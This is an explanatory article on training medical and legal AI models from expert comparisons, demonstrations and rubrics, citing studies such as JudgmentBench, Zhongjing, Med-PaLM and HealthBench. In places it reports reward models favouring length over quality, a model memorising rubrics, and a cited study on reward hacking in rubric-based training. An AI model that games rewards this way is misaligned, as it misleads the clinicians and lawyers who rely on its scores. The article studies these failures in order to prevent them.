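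A developer may have only one or two expert judgements on each pair of answers, and the reward model must also score answers that no expert has seen. The model therefore has to learn which features chosen answers tend to share. If doctors choose answers that send urgent cases to hospital, and those answers also happen to be longer, the model may learn to reward urgent referrals, length or both.

### An early medical model trained on rankings

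*Zhongjing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese medical model trained through further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, six medical postgraduates and clinical physicians ranked 20,000 of the model's outputs.

The annotators ranked four answers to each question. Each ranking provides six pairwise comparisons, but the expert reads only four texts instead of the twelve in six separate pairs. Annotators worked independently, and another medical expert decided whenever two of them ranked the answers differently. They were instructed to prioritize safety, then professionalism, then fluency.

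The researchers added a linear layer to their medical base model to make it a reward model, and trained it with the loss above, averaged over the six pairs. They started from the version before supervised fine-tuning because they thought fine-tuning on conversations might interfere with judging. They then used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

Sometimes all four answers contained errors. Ranking them would still have rewarded the least bad one, so the researchers manually replaced wrong answers with a statement that the model didn't know the answer.

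When the model was compared with and without reinforcement learning, the largest gains were in safety, which human experts judged, and in the length of the answers, which the paper took as a sign of more information. But the ranking instructions had told annotators that "overly brief language is unacceptable", so the model may simply have learned to write more.

### Training directly on experts' pairs

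DPO uses the same loss, but its rewards are its own scores, β × log(p/q). With β at 0.1, a common setting, DPO has to multiply the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's by about 1,100 to match a 66.9% preference. Because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words, raising the probability of each word in a 300-word chosen answer by only about 2.4% would be enough.

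Developers can obtain the pairs from existing scores. In *Direct Clinician Preference Optimization*, a student project at Stanford, Dalmaz, Reinhart and Timmerman used scores that clinicians had given to summaries of medical texts in an earlier study. They treated summaries with positive totals as winners and those with negative totals as losers. Training with DPO took about two minutes and raised the overlap between the model's summaries of chest X-ray reports and the reference summaries by about one point on a 100-point scale. No clinician judged the new summaries. In one example, the model placed a finding on the wrong side of the chest both before and after DPO.

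*MentalHospital* (2026) used clinicians' time more selectively. The researchers trained a model to assess psychiatric consultations and looked for cases where it was unsure. For each of these cases, a clinician picked the best of five candidate assessments, each with a score and a rationale, and the researchers built DPO pairs from the choice.

DPO gives one label to the whole answer, although a few words may decide whether it is safe. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) compared training methods for models that interpret medical images and found that ordinary DPO put the least reward on the phrases that determined clinical correctness. Using reference answers as the preferred examples made this problem worse, because they differed in style from the model's own answers. The model became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones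 without becoming more accurate.

The remedy was to edit the model's own answers as little as possible, so that the two versions differed only in the clinically decisive words. For the swollen calf, a doctor could change only the advice on when to seek care in the friendly reply about stretches. The model would then learn little from the pair except the urgency.

Learning from a fixed set of answers may also limit DPO. When Geng and colleagues tested DPO against two reinforcement learning algorithms, it had the lowest overall accuracy, at 72.1% against 74.2% and 76.4%. They derived their pairs from rubric scores, so the result may not hold when doctors choose between answers directly.

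DPO can also damage one skill while improving another. In the infertility study by Liu and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of the model's treatment choices slightly, from 73.8% to 75.0%. But the share of initial diagnoses that at least partly matched the patient's record fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. An average over all the tasks would have hidden much of that drop.

### Lawyers try both methods

JudgmentBench tested comparisons and rubrics on the same legal tasks with the same group of experts. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, 16 on business transactions and 14 on litigation. One task was to write questions that a court could put to prospective jurors, and another was to write an email telling a client what it must not do between signing a deal and closing it.

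The researchers needed to know which documents were better without relying on either method. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. They produced 50 versions at each level for every task. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those a firm might see in its associates' work.

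For each task, a lawyer received three documents, one from each level. The lawyer either scored each document against the task's rubric or compared the documents in three pairs, then used the other method for the next task. The 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Result | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
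| Individual judgements favouring the intended better document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where "excellent" came out above "intermediate" overall | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

If a lawyer's time is worth $125 an hour, the median comparison costs about $4 and the median rubric score about $10. Whether comparisons save money overall depends on the number of documents, because the number of possible pairs grows faster. At these speeds, comparing every pair among five documents takes 19 minutes and scoring all five takes 24. With ten documents, comparing every pair takes 86 minutes and scoring them all takes 47. A developer can skip some pairs, but then has less evidence about each document. These figures exclude the time experts spent writing the rubrics.

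Comparing answers isn't always quicker than scoring them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions in about 10 seconds each, and comparisons weren't significantly faster than ratings. The paper suggests the task was too simple for the method to make much difference.

### Why the two measures differ so much

The gap between the two methods looks very large in the rank correlation but modest in individual judgements, because the researchers combined many lawyers' judgements before calculating the rank correlation.

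Each pair of levels in each task received about 17 comparisons. If every lawyer has a 66.9% chance of choosing the document intended to be better, and they judge independently, a majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time, so a group can be much more reliable than its members. If that chance were 54.2%, the rate for rubrics, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time.

Rank correlation then exaggerates the difference, because it uses only the final order. It is 1 when the three levels are in the intended order, 0.5 when two neighbours are swapped and −1 when the order is reversed. A tiny difference in average score can therefore change a task's correlation substantially.

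Adding more lawyers also can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. If the rubric gives no points for nuance, lawyers can apply it perfectly and still not give the more nuanced document a higher score. In JudgmentBench, documents from different levels received the same points in about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, so most of the criteria did little to separate the levels.

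Which measure matters more depends on how the developer will use the judgements. A developer that is ranking a few models, with many votes on each, can rely on the group's order. If it buys one judgement per pair for training, about a third of the labels will contradict the intended order.

### How much of the preference was for length

The better documents in JudgmentBench were almost always longer, and the "excellent" ones were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. Always picking the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons, far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

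Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to return and judge 300 altered pairs. They kept the "excellent" document in each pair and generated a new version of the weaker one, making it longer than the "excellent" document by as much as it had been shorter. If the original documents had 2,000 and 1,000 words, for example, the new version would have about 3,000. The lawyers chose the "excellent" document in 43.7% of the altered pairs, compared with 70.3% of the original pairs.

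The researchers split the original preference into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q. They assumed that reversing the lengths would reverse L and leave Q unchanged:

- before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. Length therefore accounted for about 66% of the preference above chance (95% confidence interval about 44% to 94%). For documents of equal length, the model predicts lawyers would choose the "excellent" one 57.0% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures come from different sets of judgements. Longer documents may also have earned more rubric points.

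The lawyers may have preferred longer documents partly because they were better. A longer contract review can cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and the new versions may have added useful analysis. The size of the gap in length also made little difference to the lawyers' choices. They chose the document intended to be better 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

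The time the lawyers took is a reason for suspicion, though. In about half of the original pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. At 240 words a minute, reading just the extra words takes about two and a half minutes, longer than the median comparison. Lawyers saw each document in two pairs, so they didn't have to start afresh every time, but many must have skimmed, and someone skimming can easily mistake length for thoroughness.

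### Other reasons for caution

Real legal work is often strong in one respect and weak in another, but the prompts in JudgmentBench raised or lowered all six qualities together. This may have made the better document easier to recognise at a glance. The researchers also tested only the rubrics that came with the tasks. Most of the 84 criteria they examined checked for completeness, so rubrics that focused more on judgement or nuance might have done better.

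Comparisons had the smallest advantage over rubrics among the most experienced lawyers. Those with at least 20 years in practice chose the document intended to be better in 55.7% of comparisons, against 50.6% with rubrics. For lawyers with four to seven years, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or may have had a different idea of good work from the one in the prompts, but there were only seven of them, too few to tell.

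All the lawyers worked under US law, and the tasks came from the kind of work large commercial firms do. None involved criminal, family or immigration law, where a client's liberty or home may be at stake. The researchers also didn't train a model on either the comparisons or the scores. Comparisons recovered the intended order better, but a reward model trained on them might also have learned to favour long documents.

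### What rubrics still offer

Scoring answers with a rubric leaves a record that someone else can check. If a model's total score falls after an update, the developer can see whether the model has stopped warning about filing deadlines or started inventing cases. A thousand comparisons might show only that lawyers now prefer a competing model's answers.

Rubrics are also easier to reuse. A developer can score a new model without asking experts to compare it with every earlier one. When a regulator issues a new warning about a drug, a doctor can add a criterion and the developer can rescore old answers. Old comparisons would still reflect what doctors knew when they made them. A rubric score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, as it did for Harvey's Tenet.

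Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. An expert could read the rubric first as a reminder of what to look for, then choose between the answers without having to add up points. Researchers could also derive criteria from the experts' choices. For example, if lawyers keep preferring memos that commit to a recommendation, researchers can write that down as a criterion and test whether it predicts the lawyers' later choices.

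Another option is to show experts two answers together and ask them to score each one. *MENLO* (2025) tested this with model judges, which scored answers much more reliably in pairs than one at a time. The same may be true of doctors and lawyers, and their scores would also show when both answers are poor.

Comparing answers takes longer when experts also check each one against a detailed rubric. The physicians who did this for Geng and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for each pair. A developer could use quick comparisons for most answers and reserve the slower method for those that could cause serious harm.

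### Setting up a fair comparison

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) collected 1,571 comparisons from clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and chose between answers from two randomly selected models. The site hid the models' names, since a doctor who knows which company's model wrote an answer may judge the company instead of the answer. Developers should also remove names or stock phrases from the answers that reveal the model.

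The order of the answers should be random, because some people favour whichever answer they read first. Showing the same expert a few pairs twice, with the order swapped, reveals how often order alone changes the choice.

The developer also has to decide whether to allow ties. Lawyers in JudgmentBench had to choose even when it felt "like a coin toss". With many votes, this captures slight preferences and the random choices roughly cancel out, but with only one vote, the training data doesn't distinguish a random choice from a firm conviction. Allowing ties also reduces apparent disagreement. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that a model judge and volunteer native speakers picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time when neither called a tie, and concluded that they disagreed mostly over what counted as a tie.

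The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena's solution, which gives a comparison with a winner twice the weight of a tie, so that a tie counts as half a win for each side.

MedArena let clinicians choose "neither" as well as "tie", because two equally good answers are very different from two dangerous ones. One clinician wrote that both models were wrong about a tissue sample and that one had mistaken brain for liver. Forcing the clinician to pick one would have labeled a wrong answer as preferred.

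Experts need a separate option for saying that they can't judge a task. In JudgmentBench, lawyers skipped a task on jury questions 2.9% of the time when they reached it, compared with 22.2% for a summary of a credit agreement. Without the option to skip, litigators would have guessed at some of the labels on credit agreements.

Written reasons help explain an expert's choice, but few people volunteer them. Clinicians on MedArena explained 153 of their choices, just under 10%. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. People who volunteer reasons may not be typical, so a developer would learn more by requiring a sentence of explanation for a random sample of pairs, and for every pair where the expert sees a risk of harm.

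Reading time is worth recording too. The median comparison on MedArena took 55 seconds, but a typical pair of answers contained about 8,200 characters, which would take five to six minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Some clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but many probably chose without reading both answers to the end.

### Controlling for length

A developer can adjust for length when it fits the Bradley-Terry model, by adding a term for the difference between the two answers:

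P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γ × d)))

Here d is how much longer A is than B, on a standardised scale, and γ measures how strongly raters favour longer answers. The fit estimates γ together with the rewards, so the rewards compare the models as if their answers were equally long. Similar terms can adjust for headings, lists and bold text.

On MedArena, the preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. After Wu and colleagues controlled for formatting and for which models wrote the answers, length no longer had a clear effect. Bold text had a clear effect, and lists counted slightly against an answer. The adjustment hardly changed the ratings overall (the correlation between the original and adjusted ratings was 0.96), but it changed the order at the top.

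The effect of length has to be estimated separately for each project. *RSI Arena* (2026), which did not involve doctors or lawyers, estimated this effect (γ) at 0.17 in one stage, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and at 0.39 in the next, clearly distinguishable from zero.

Adjusting for length works poorly when length is correlated with other features. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes by users of a French chatbot comparison site and still found it hard to separate the effects of length, bold text and lists. In JudgmentBench, the better document was longer 99.3% of the time, so no formula could have reliably separated length from quality in the original data, and the researchers had to create new documents.

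A developer can avoid much of this by asking for answers of similar length. It should still include some pairs that differ in length, because users will receive answers of different lengths, and the difference can matter to an expert's choice. A doctor may rightly prefer two clear sentences telling a man to have his leg examined today over a page about what might be wrong with it.

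## Having experts write or correct answers for the model to imitate

Comparisons and scores are of limited use when every answer has the same fault. If all the replies about the swollen calf leave out the possible clot, a doctor can mark them down, but needs to write a demonstration to supply the missing warning.

### Forty answers from five clinicians

Google researchers built Med-PaLM, one of the first medical chat models, with only 40 demonstrations. They started from Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes how five clinicians in the US and UK wrote the demonstrations by answering health questions from the public. The clinicians threw out any question they felt they couldn't answer ideally, for instance because nobody knew the answer.

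The researchers put a string of adjustable numbers in front of every question and tuned only those numbers, leaving the model's weights unchanged, to make the model more likely to produce the clinicians' answers. Med-PaLM therefore had the same stored knowledge as Flan-PaLM, and any improvement had to come from using that knowledge differently.

Researchers tested Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM on 140 new questions, which clinicians also answered. A panel of nine clinicians rated the answers, one clinician per answer, without knowing who or what had written them. Flan-PaLM agreed with the scientific consensus in 61.9% of its answers and Med-PaLM in 92.9%, the same as the clinicians. Flan-PaLM left out important information in 47.2% of its answers and Med-PaLM in 15.1%.

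Errors did not fall. Raters found incorrect or inappropriate content in 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's answers, 18.7% of Med-PaLM's and 1.4% of the clinicians'. The two models differ by about four answers out of 140, which could easily be chance, but Med-PaLM had about 24 more flawed answers than the clinicians.

The sample answers suggest that Med-PaLM had learned a general plan for answering medical questions. Asked how to tell whether ear pain is serious, it listed infections and earwax, then the rarer dangers of a brain tumour or a stroke, and finally the symptoms that should send someone to a doctor. Its answer about night sweats followed much the same plan. Forty examples can teach a plan like that, including the habit of saying when to see a doctor, but they can't supply all the facts needed to fill it in. A model that covers more in its answers also has more chances to be wrong. Because the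 clinicians had removed the questions they couldn't answer well, the model had no examples of how to handle such questions.

Google's next version, Med-PaLM 2, scored 85% on medical exam questions, about 18 points more than its predecessor, and did considerably better on long answers, according to *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025). It used a newer base model, so the gain isn't evidence that having clinicians write more answers helps. General-purpose chatbots have since overtaken both models.

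### Agreeing on a format before training

Five clinicians writing 40 answers can keep to one style, but larger collections usually vary more. *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small open model, LLaMA-2, to turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinic note. The largest public dataset had 207 conversations with notes that experts had corrected. But the notes varied so much in layout, style and quality that the researchers decided not to use them as a standard to copy.

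A panel of internal medicine physicians agreed on one "best practice" format instead. The researchers kept the conversations, discarded the notes, and had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write new ones in the agreed format for the model to imitate. Gemini also produced 1,291 more conversations with notes.

The researchers used half of this material for supervised fine-tuning and the other half for DPO, with Gemini's note as the preferred answer and LLaMA-2's attempt as the rejected one. They measured how closely the model's wording matched Gemini's on a scale from 0 to 1. For the "Assessment and Plan" section, where a doctor explains the diagnosis and what to do next, the chat model scored 0.45 before this training. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.33, and DPO then raised it to 0.49.

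It seems odd that training the model to imitate the target notes made its own notes less like them. One clue is that the fine-tuned notes the researchers examined were still too wordy. In fine-tuning, the model sees only the target note. DPO also shows it one of its own notes as something to avoid, so training can directly discourage padding.

To make the final version, LLaMA-Clinic, the researchers added pretraining on hospital summaries and two rounds of DPO on physicians' choices. Three physicians then rated notes for 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them, and 90.4% of their ratings of LLaMA-Clinic's notes were "acceptable" or better. On readiness for real use, its plans scored 0.1 points out of 5 higher than the physicians' plans (4.2 against 4.1 in the paper's abstract, 4.1 against 4.0 in its results). But its notes were slightly less accurate than the physicians',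 and Gemini's notes scored highest on every criterion. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors may forgive small errors in a note that needs little editing, which is a reason to score accuracy separately.

Both models are long out of date. The format also came from internal medicine physicians at a single organisation, and the researchers warn that it may not suit, say, orthopaedic surgeons.

### Learning from doctors' corrections

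Many clinicians now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which they correct before signing. These corrections give developers a steady supply of demonstrations from clinicians' normal work. The difficulty is that the doctor often has information the software lacks.

Supervised fine-tuning tries to reduce this loss for each sample text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

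Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the sample's first word, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second, and so on. Training raises all these probabilities, whether or not the input supports the words. Suppose a doctor corrects the note on the man with the swollen calf by adding that an ultrasound found no clot. If nobody mentioned the scan in the recorded conversation, the model can reproduce that sentence only by guessing. After enough examples like this, it may learn that notes about swollen legs contain scan results, and start making them up.

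Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial note-writing product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support.

Real edits of this kind are not public, so the researchers simulated them for their training experiment. Three small open models each drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays from the patients' records. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of summaries that clinicians had written at the time. The researchers trained each model on the edited versions of its own drafts.

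The trained models' summaries shared more medical terms with the clinicians' summaries, but all three models became less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma. Training on summaries clinicians had written themselves led to similar problems, so the simulated editing was not the only cause. Even a skilled author's example can harm training if it uses information the model doesn't have.

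Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 check every edit against the patient's records and undo the unsupported ones. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries in a small check on ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on the raw edits. The model trained on the filtered edits did as well as or better than the untrained one in nine.

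For edits to Gemma's drafts, the filter agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the records supported a change, but only 52% of the time about whether an edit reflected one clinician's personal taste. On the question of taste, the clinicians themselves were unanimous for just 64% of the edits. Some supporting records were also missing from the database, so a few well-founded edits may have looked made up.

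Deleting an edit that the input doesn't support also discards what the doctor knew. If the edit mentions an ultrasound result missing from the input, the developer could add that result, where it can be obtained, and keep the doctor's sentence. The model would then learn to report a scan when the input includes one.

### Answers that helped only on the training questions

Another problem in Lyu and colleagues' HealthBench pilot, described earlier, was that fine-tuning raised the score only on questions the model had trained on. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the rubric, a model's draft and a clinician's ideal answer for each of 3,000 questions. GPT-5.1 used the rubric to write three answers to each question, 9,000 in all. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 9,000 twice.

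Almost all of the rise on those questions, from 41.3% to about 52%, came during the first pass. Lyu and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised the rubrics, and took this as a reason to use rubrics as rewards instead.

A demonstration shows a decision but often not the rule behind it. Suppose the rubric for one case gives points for asking whether the patient takes blood thinners. All three sample answers for that case include the question, so the model learns to ask it there, but the answers don't show which other patients need the same question.

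The loss formula makes this worse because it counts every word equally. For example, in a 300-word reply, the model might give the word "today", in "have the leg examined today", a probability of 20%, and each of the other 299 words 80%. "Today" would add about 1.6 to the loss, and the other words would add about 67 in total. The word that matters most to the patient would make up roughly 2% of the loss, so much of the training would go into ordinary phrasing. *RSIMed* (2026), a paper on training medical models, cites earlier research showing that text written by a stronger "teacher" model can improve style more than ability.

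The pilot tested expert writing only indirectly, because GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and used the clinicians' versions just as a guide. The researchers did not train a second model on the clinicians' own words for comparison. They also tried only one small model, and a larger one might have learned more general lessons.

Much of the contrast with Med-PaLM's 40 examples probably comes from the models each project started with. Flan-PaLM left important information out of nearly half its answers, so learning to plan an answer better helped with almost any question. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through general training as an assistant, so it had less to learn about planning answers, and the skills it still lacked were harder to learn by copying.

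### Demonstrations from lawyers

The clearest published legal result comes from *Lawyer LLaMA* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which trained versions of a Chinese legal model on worked explanations of questions from the national judicial exam. One version learned from 850 explanations written by experts. Another learned from 42,000 that ChatGPT wrote along with its own answers to the questions. A third learned from 6,000 that ChatGPT wrote after being given the correct answers.

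ChatGPT's answers to the exam questions were often wrong, and even when they were right, its explanations were often illogical or contained invented material. Three annotators with legal backgrounds, who could look things up, ranked the models' replies to 37 real questions about marriage law. The model trained on the 850 expert explanations ranked best overall.

The experiment suggests that a small amount of reliable writing is better than a large amount of unreliable writing. It is weak evidence about experts and today's models, which make far fewer mistakes on exam questions. By 2025, developers had mostly chosen the cheaper source anyway. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that general models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had written most of the fine-tuning data for legal models. The Korean developers of *LegalMidm* (2026), however, asked the people who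 built their data for proof of legal qualifications.

Thomson Reuters has more legal writing by experts than almost any other developer. Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote in March that its thousands of attorney-editors and other specialists "shape and fine-tune the AI" behind its legal assistant. The company has trained its own model, Thomson, on material from Westlaw and Practical Law, two legal reference services, but says it has used less than ten per cent of its content so far. That material went into continued pretraining, which doesn't by itself teach a model how to answer a client.

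Thomson Reuters also warns that specialising a model can damage it. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that the Thomson model narrowly beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on completeness and factuality for tax, legal and news content, but was about 15 points behind both on factuality for open-web content. These scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't measure how much the attorneys' work contributed.

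Harvey's lawyers have explained their methods as well as written examples. When the company worked with OpenAI on an earlier model for case-law research, Harvey's Pereyra told OpenAI that much of the work involved "having our lawyers explain how case law research works".

The legal equivalent of a doctor's corrected note would be a contract that a law firm drafted with AI and then revised. Harvey says it never uses customer data for training, which protects clients but rules out this source. Neither Harvey nor Thomson Reuters appears to have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without lawyers' written answers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those answers improve the models, or by how much.

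### Models that write better answers than doctors

Imitation makes less sense once the model writes better than the expert. OpenAI found signs of this while developing HealthBench. According to The Decoder, doctors who edited answers from models available in September 2024 could improve them, and doctors who wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, doctors' edits did not measurably improve answers from GPT-4.1 and o3.

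GPT-4.1 scored all the answers, including its own, using criteria that physicians had written. OpenAI reported that the model's judgements matched those of physicians about as well as physicians' judgements matched each other. Doctors also don't normally write long chat messages to patients, so a doctor who knows what to do about a swollen calf may still lose points for leaving out an explanation that they would have given in person if asked.

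In April 2026 OpenAI published a harder test, HealthBench Professional, based on clinicians' own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who or what wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
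| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

About a third of the examples came from doctors looking for weaknesses in models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations. If anything, both choices should have put the models at a disadvantage. The physicians scored the same as Gemini and only about four points below the standard GPT-5.4. The version in OpenAI's clinical product had a large lead, but it is unclear how much of that came from the product and how much from the way OpenAI built the test.

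In the June comparison described earlier, a panel of physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those written by other physicians. OpenAI says the preference held for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness in making health decisions. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs or referrals less often than those physicians and asked for needed context more often.

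The newsletter AI-Rx called the result suspicious, partly because the physicians had unlimited time and resources. But they may not have used all that time, since a doctor may see no reason to spend an hour polishing one reply. The stronger objection is that OpenAI chose the conversations, organised both groups of physicians and sells the winning product. OpenAI also didn't say in its announcement whether the panel knew which answers came from a model. The comparison doesn't test diagnosis in a clinic either, where a doctor can press on the calf and see how the patient walks.

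Still, the panel recorded specific faults in the physicians' answers, such as missed warning signs, so the result is hard to dismiss as a preference for polish. Developers should now expect a typical physician's answers to ordinary written health questions to be no better than a leading model's, and perhaps worse. Fine-tuning such a model on those answers could teach it to make the same omissions. Asking doctors to compare answers avoids this limit, because they can often recognise a better answer than they would have written.

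Professionals kept more of a lead on longer work, at least in 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test, used tasks from 44 occupations, including law. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished document for each. Others in the same occupation compared these documents with models' versions, all unlabelled, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's document 47.6% of the time.

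Newer models would almost certainly do better. The graded set also contained only five tasks per occupation, too few to conclude much about lawyers. OpenAI used the lawyers' documents for comparison and doesn't report training on them, so GDPval doesn't show what a model could learn by imitating them.

### When to correct a draft

GDPval does help a developer decide whether experts should write demonstrations from scratch or start from a model's draft. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for one attempt with a model as:

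time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review a model's draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and 39% of its drafts beat the expert's own work. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the task whenever the draft isn't better, the average total is 360 minutes, a saving of about 11%. For the older GPT-4o, 12.5% of drafts were better and the total was 464 minutes, so an expert would have been quicker alone.

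At these speeds, a draft saves time only if w is above about 28%. The formula assumes that the expert discards a poor draft and starts again, so it understates the saving when a few corrections would be enough. Drafts save the most time when they need little correction, but the model has the least to learn from those drafts.

### What experts can still add

Some developers no longer ask people to write the answers. For *MedPsy* (2026), a family of small medical models, a larger model, Baichuan-M3-235B, wrote every long answer in a training set of about 10 million examples. This is cheap, but the small models may learn any mistake that the larger one makes regularly.

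Others use experts to check answers that models have written. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a Chinese medical model generate several answers to each question, use other models to select the best, and have human experts verify it. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) describes a model that reads medical images. Its developers put the same question to several models and, when the answers conflict, have medically trained annotators check the facts and rank the answers. This saves time on easy cases, but if all the models make the same mistake, the annotators may not see it. Sending them a random sample of the cases where the models agree would catch some of these mistakes.

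Looking for the model's faults is a better use of a specialist's time than writing another competent answer to a common question. In GDPval, graders reviewed the GPT-5 work that had been judged worse than a professional's and classed about 3% of it as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. An expert who writes ordinary answers will seldom address failures that rare, but one who tries to make the model fail can find several of the same kind and write corrected versions.

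Experts are also needed to decide what a good answer should look like. The physicians in the clinical-note study agreed on a format once, and Gemini applied it to more than a thousand conversations. Similarly, housing lawyers could decide that every answer about withholding rent must first establish where the tenant lives.

Demonstrations written by experts are still worth paying for on subjects where models have few examples to learn from, such as a rare disease or a local housing rule that changed last month. They are most useful in contrasting sets. A doctor could write one reply to a man whose left calf swelled after a flight, another to a woman whose ankles both swell slightly every hot summer, and a third to a footballer with a bruise from a kick. A model trained only on the first reply might send everyone with a sore leg for a scan. Training on all three gives it some evidence of which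 details make a case urgent.

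## Writing rubrics with experts and training on them

In a rubric, a doctor can state as a criterion why they sent one patient for a scan and reassured another, whereas a model trained on demonstrations has to infer the reason. A model judge can then check thousands of new answers against that criterion.

### Writing criteria that others can check

Suppose a man writes that his chest feels tight and asks what he can take for it. A doctor might write three criteria.

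| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Tells him to call emergency services now | +5 |
| Asks when the pain started | +3 |
| Gives a dose of a medicine without checking for contraindications (conditions or other drugs that would make it dangerous) | −4 |

An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible, which here is 8. An answer that tells him to call an ambulance but also gives an unchecked dose scores (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125. Without the dose, it would score 0.625.

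Each criterion should describe one thing that a grader can see in the answer. "Handles the emergency well" is too vague, because graders have to decide for themselves what it means. "Tells him to call emergency services and unlock the front door" combines two instructions, so a grader may not know how to score an answer that gives only one. The criterion about asking when the pain started also has a flaw, because an answer earns the 3 points even if it asks before mentioning the ambulance. The doctor could fix this by requiring the emergency advice to come first.

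Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add that a grader should be able to apply each criterion without specialist knowledge. The criterion "Recommends a safe dose" fails this test unless it names the dose. They also want rubrics to cover several aspects of quality, include common mistakes, and give more points for what matters most.

Choosing the points is difficult. One of their examples concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer advises only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has 22 points to gain. An answer that recommended all 780 units at once could still earn 5 for the formula and 3 for using the patient's details, then lose 1 for ignoring the risk. It would score 32% even though the reference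 answer treats its advice as unsafe.

### How scores change the model

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's answers with each other. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and a model judge scores each one against the rubric. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage, which measures how far it is above or below the group:

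advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training makes the two higher-scoring answers more probable and the other two less probable.

Scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would give the same advantages, so the model can learn a lot from the best of four very poor answers. It learns nothing from a criterion that every answer fails, so if all four leave out a warning, the model may still need a demonstration that includes it.

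Researchers also calculate rubric scores in different ways. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) counts an avoided fault as points earned. This gives the chest-pain answer with the unchecked dose 5 out of 12, or 0.42, and gives an answer about the weather 0.33 for not recommending a drug. GRPO gives the same advantages either way, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. But average scores from projects that use different formulas may not be comparable.

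### HealthBench as a common test

Most of the medical projects report results on HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations with laypeople and clinicians. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, so each conversation has nearly ten of its own on average. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

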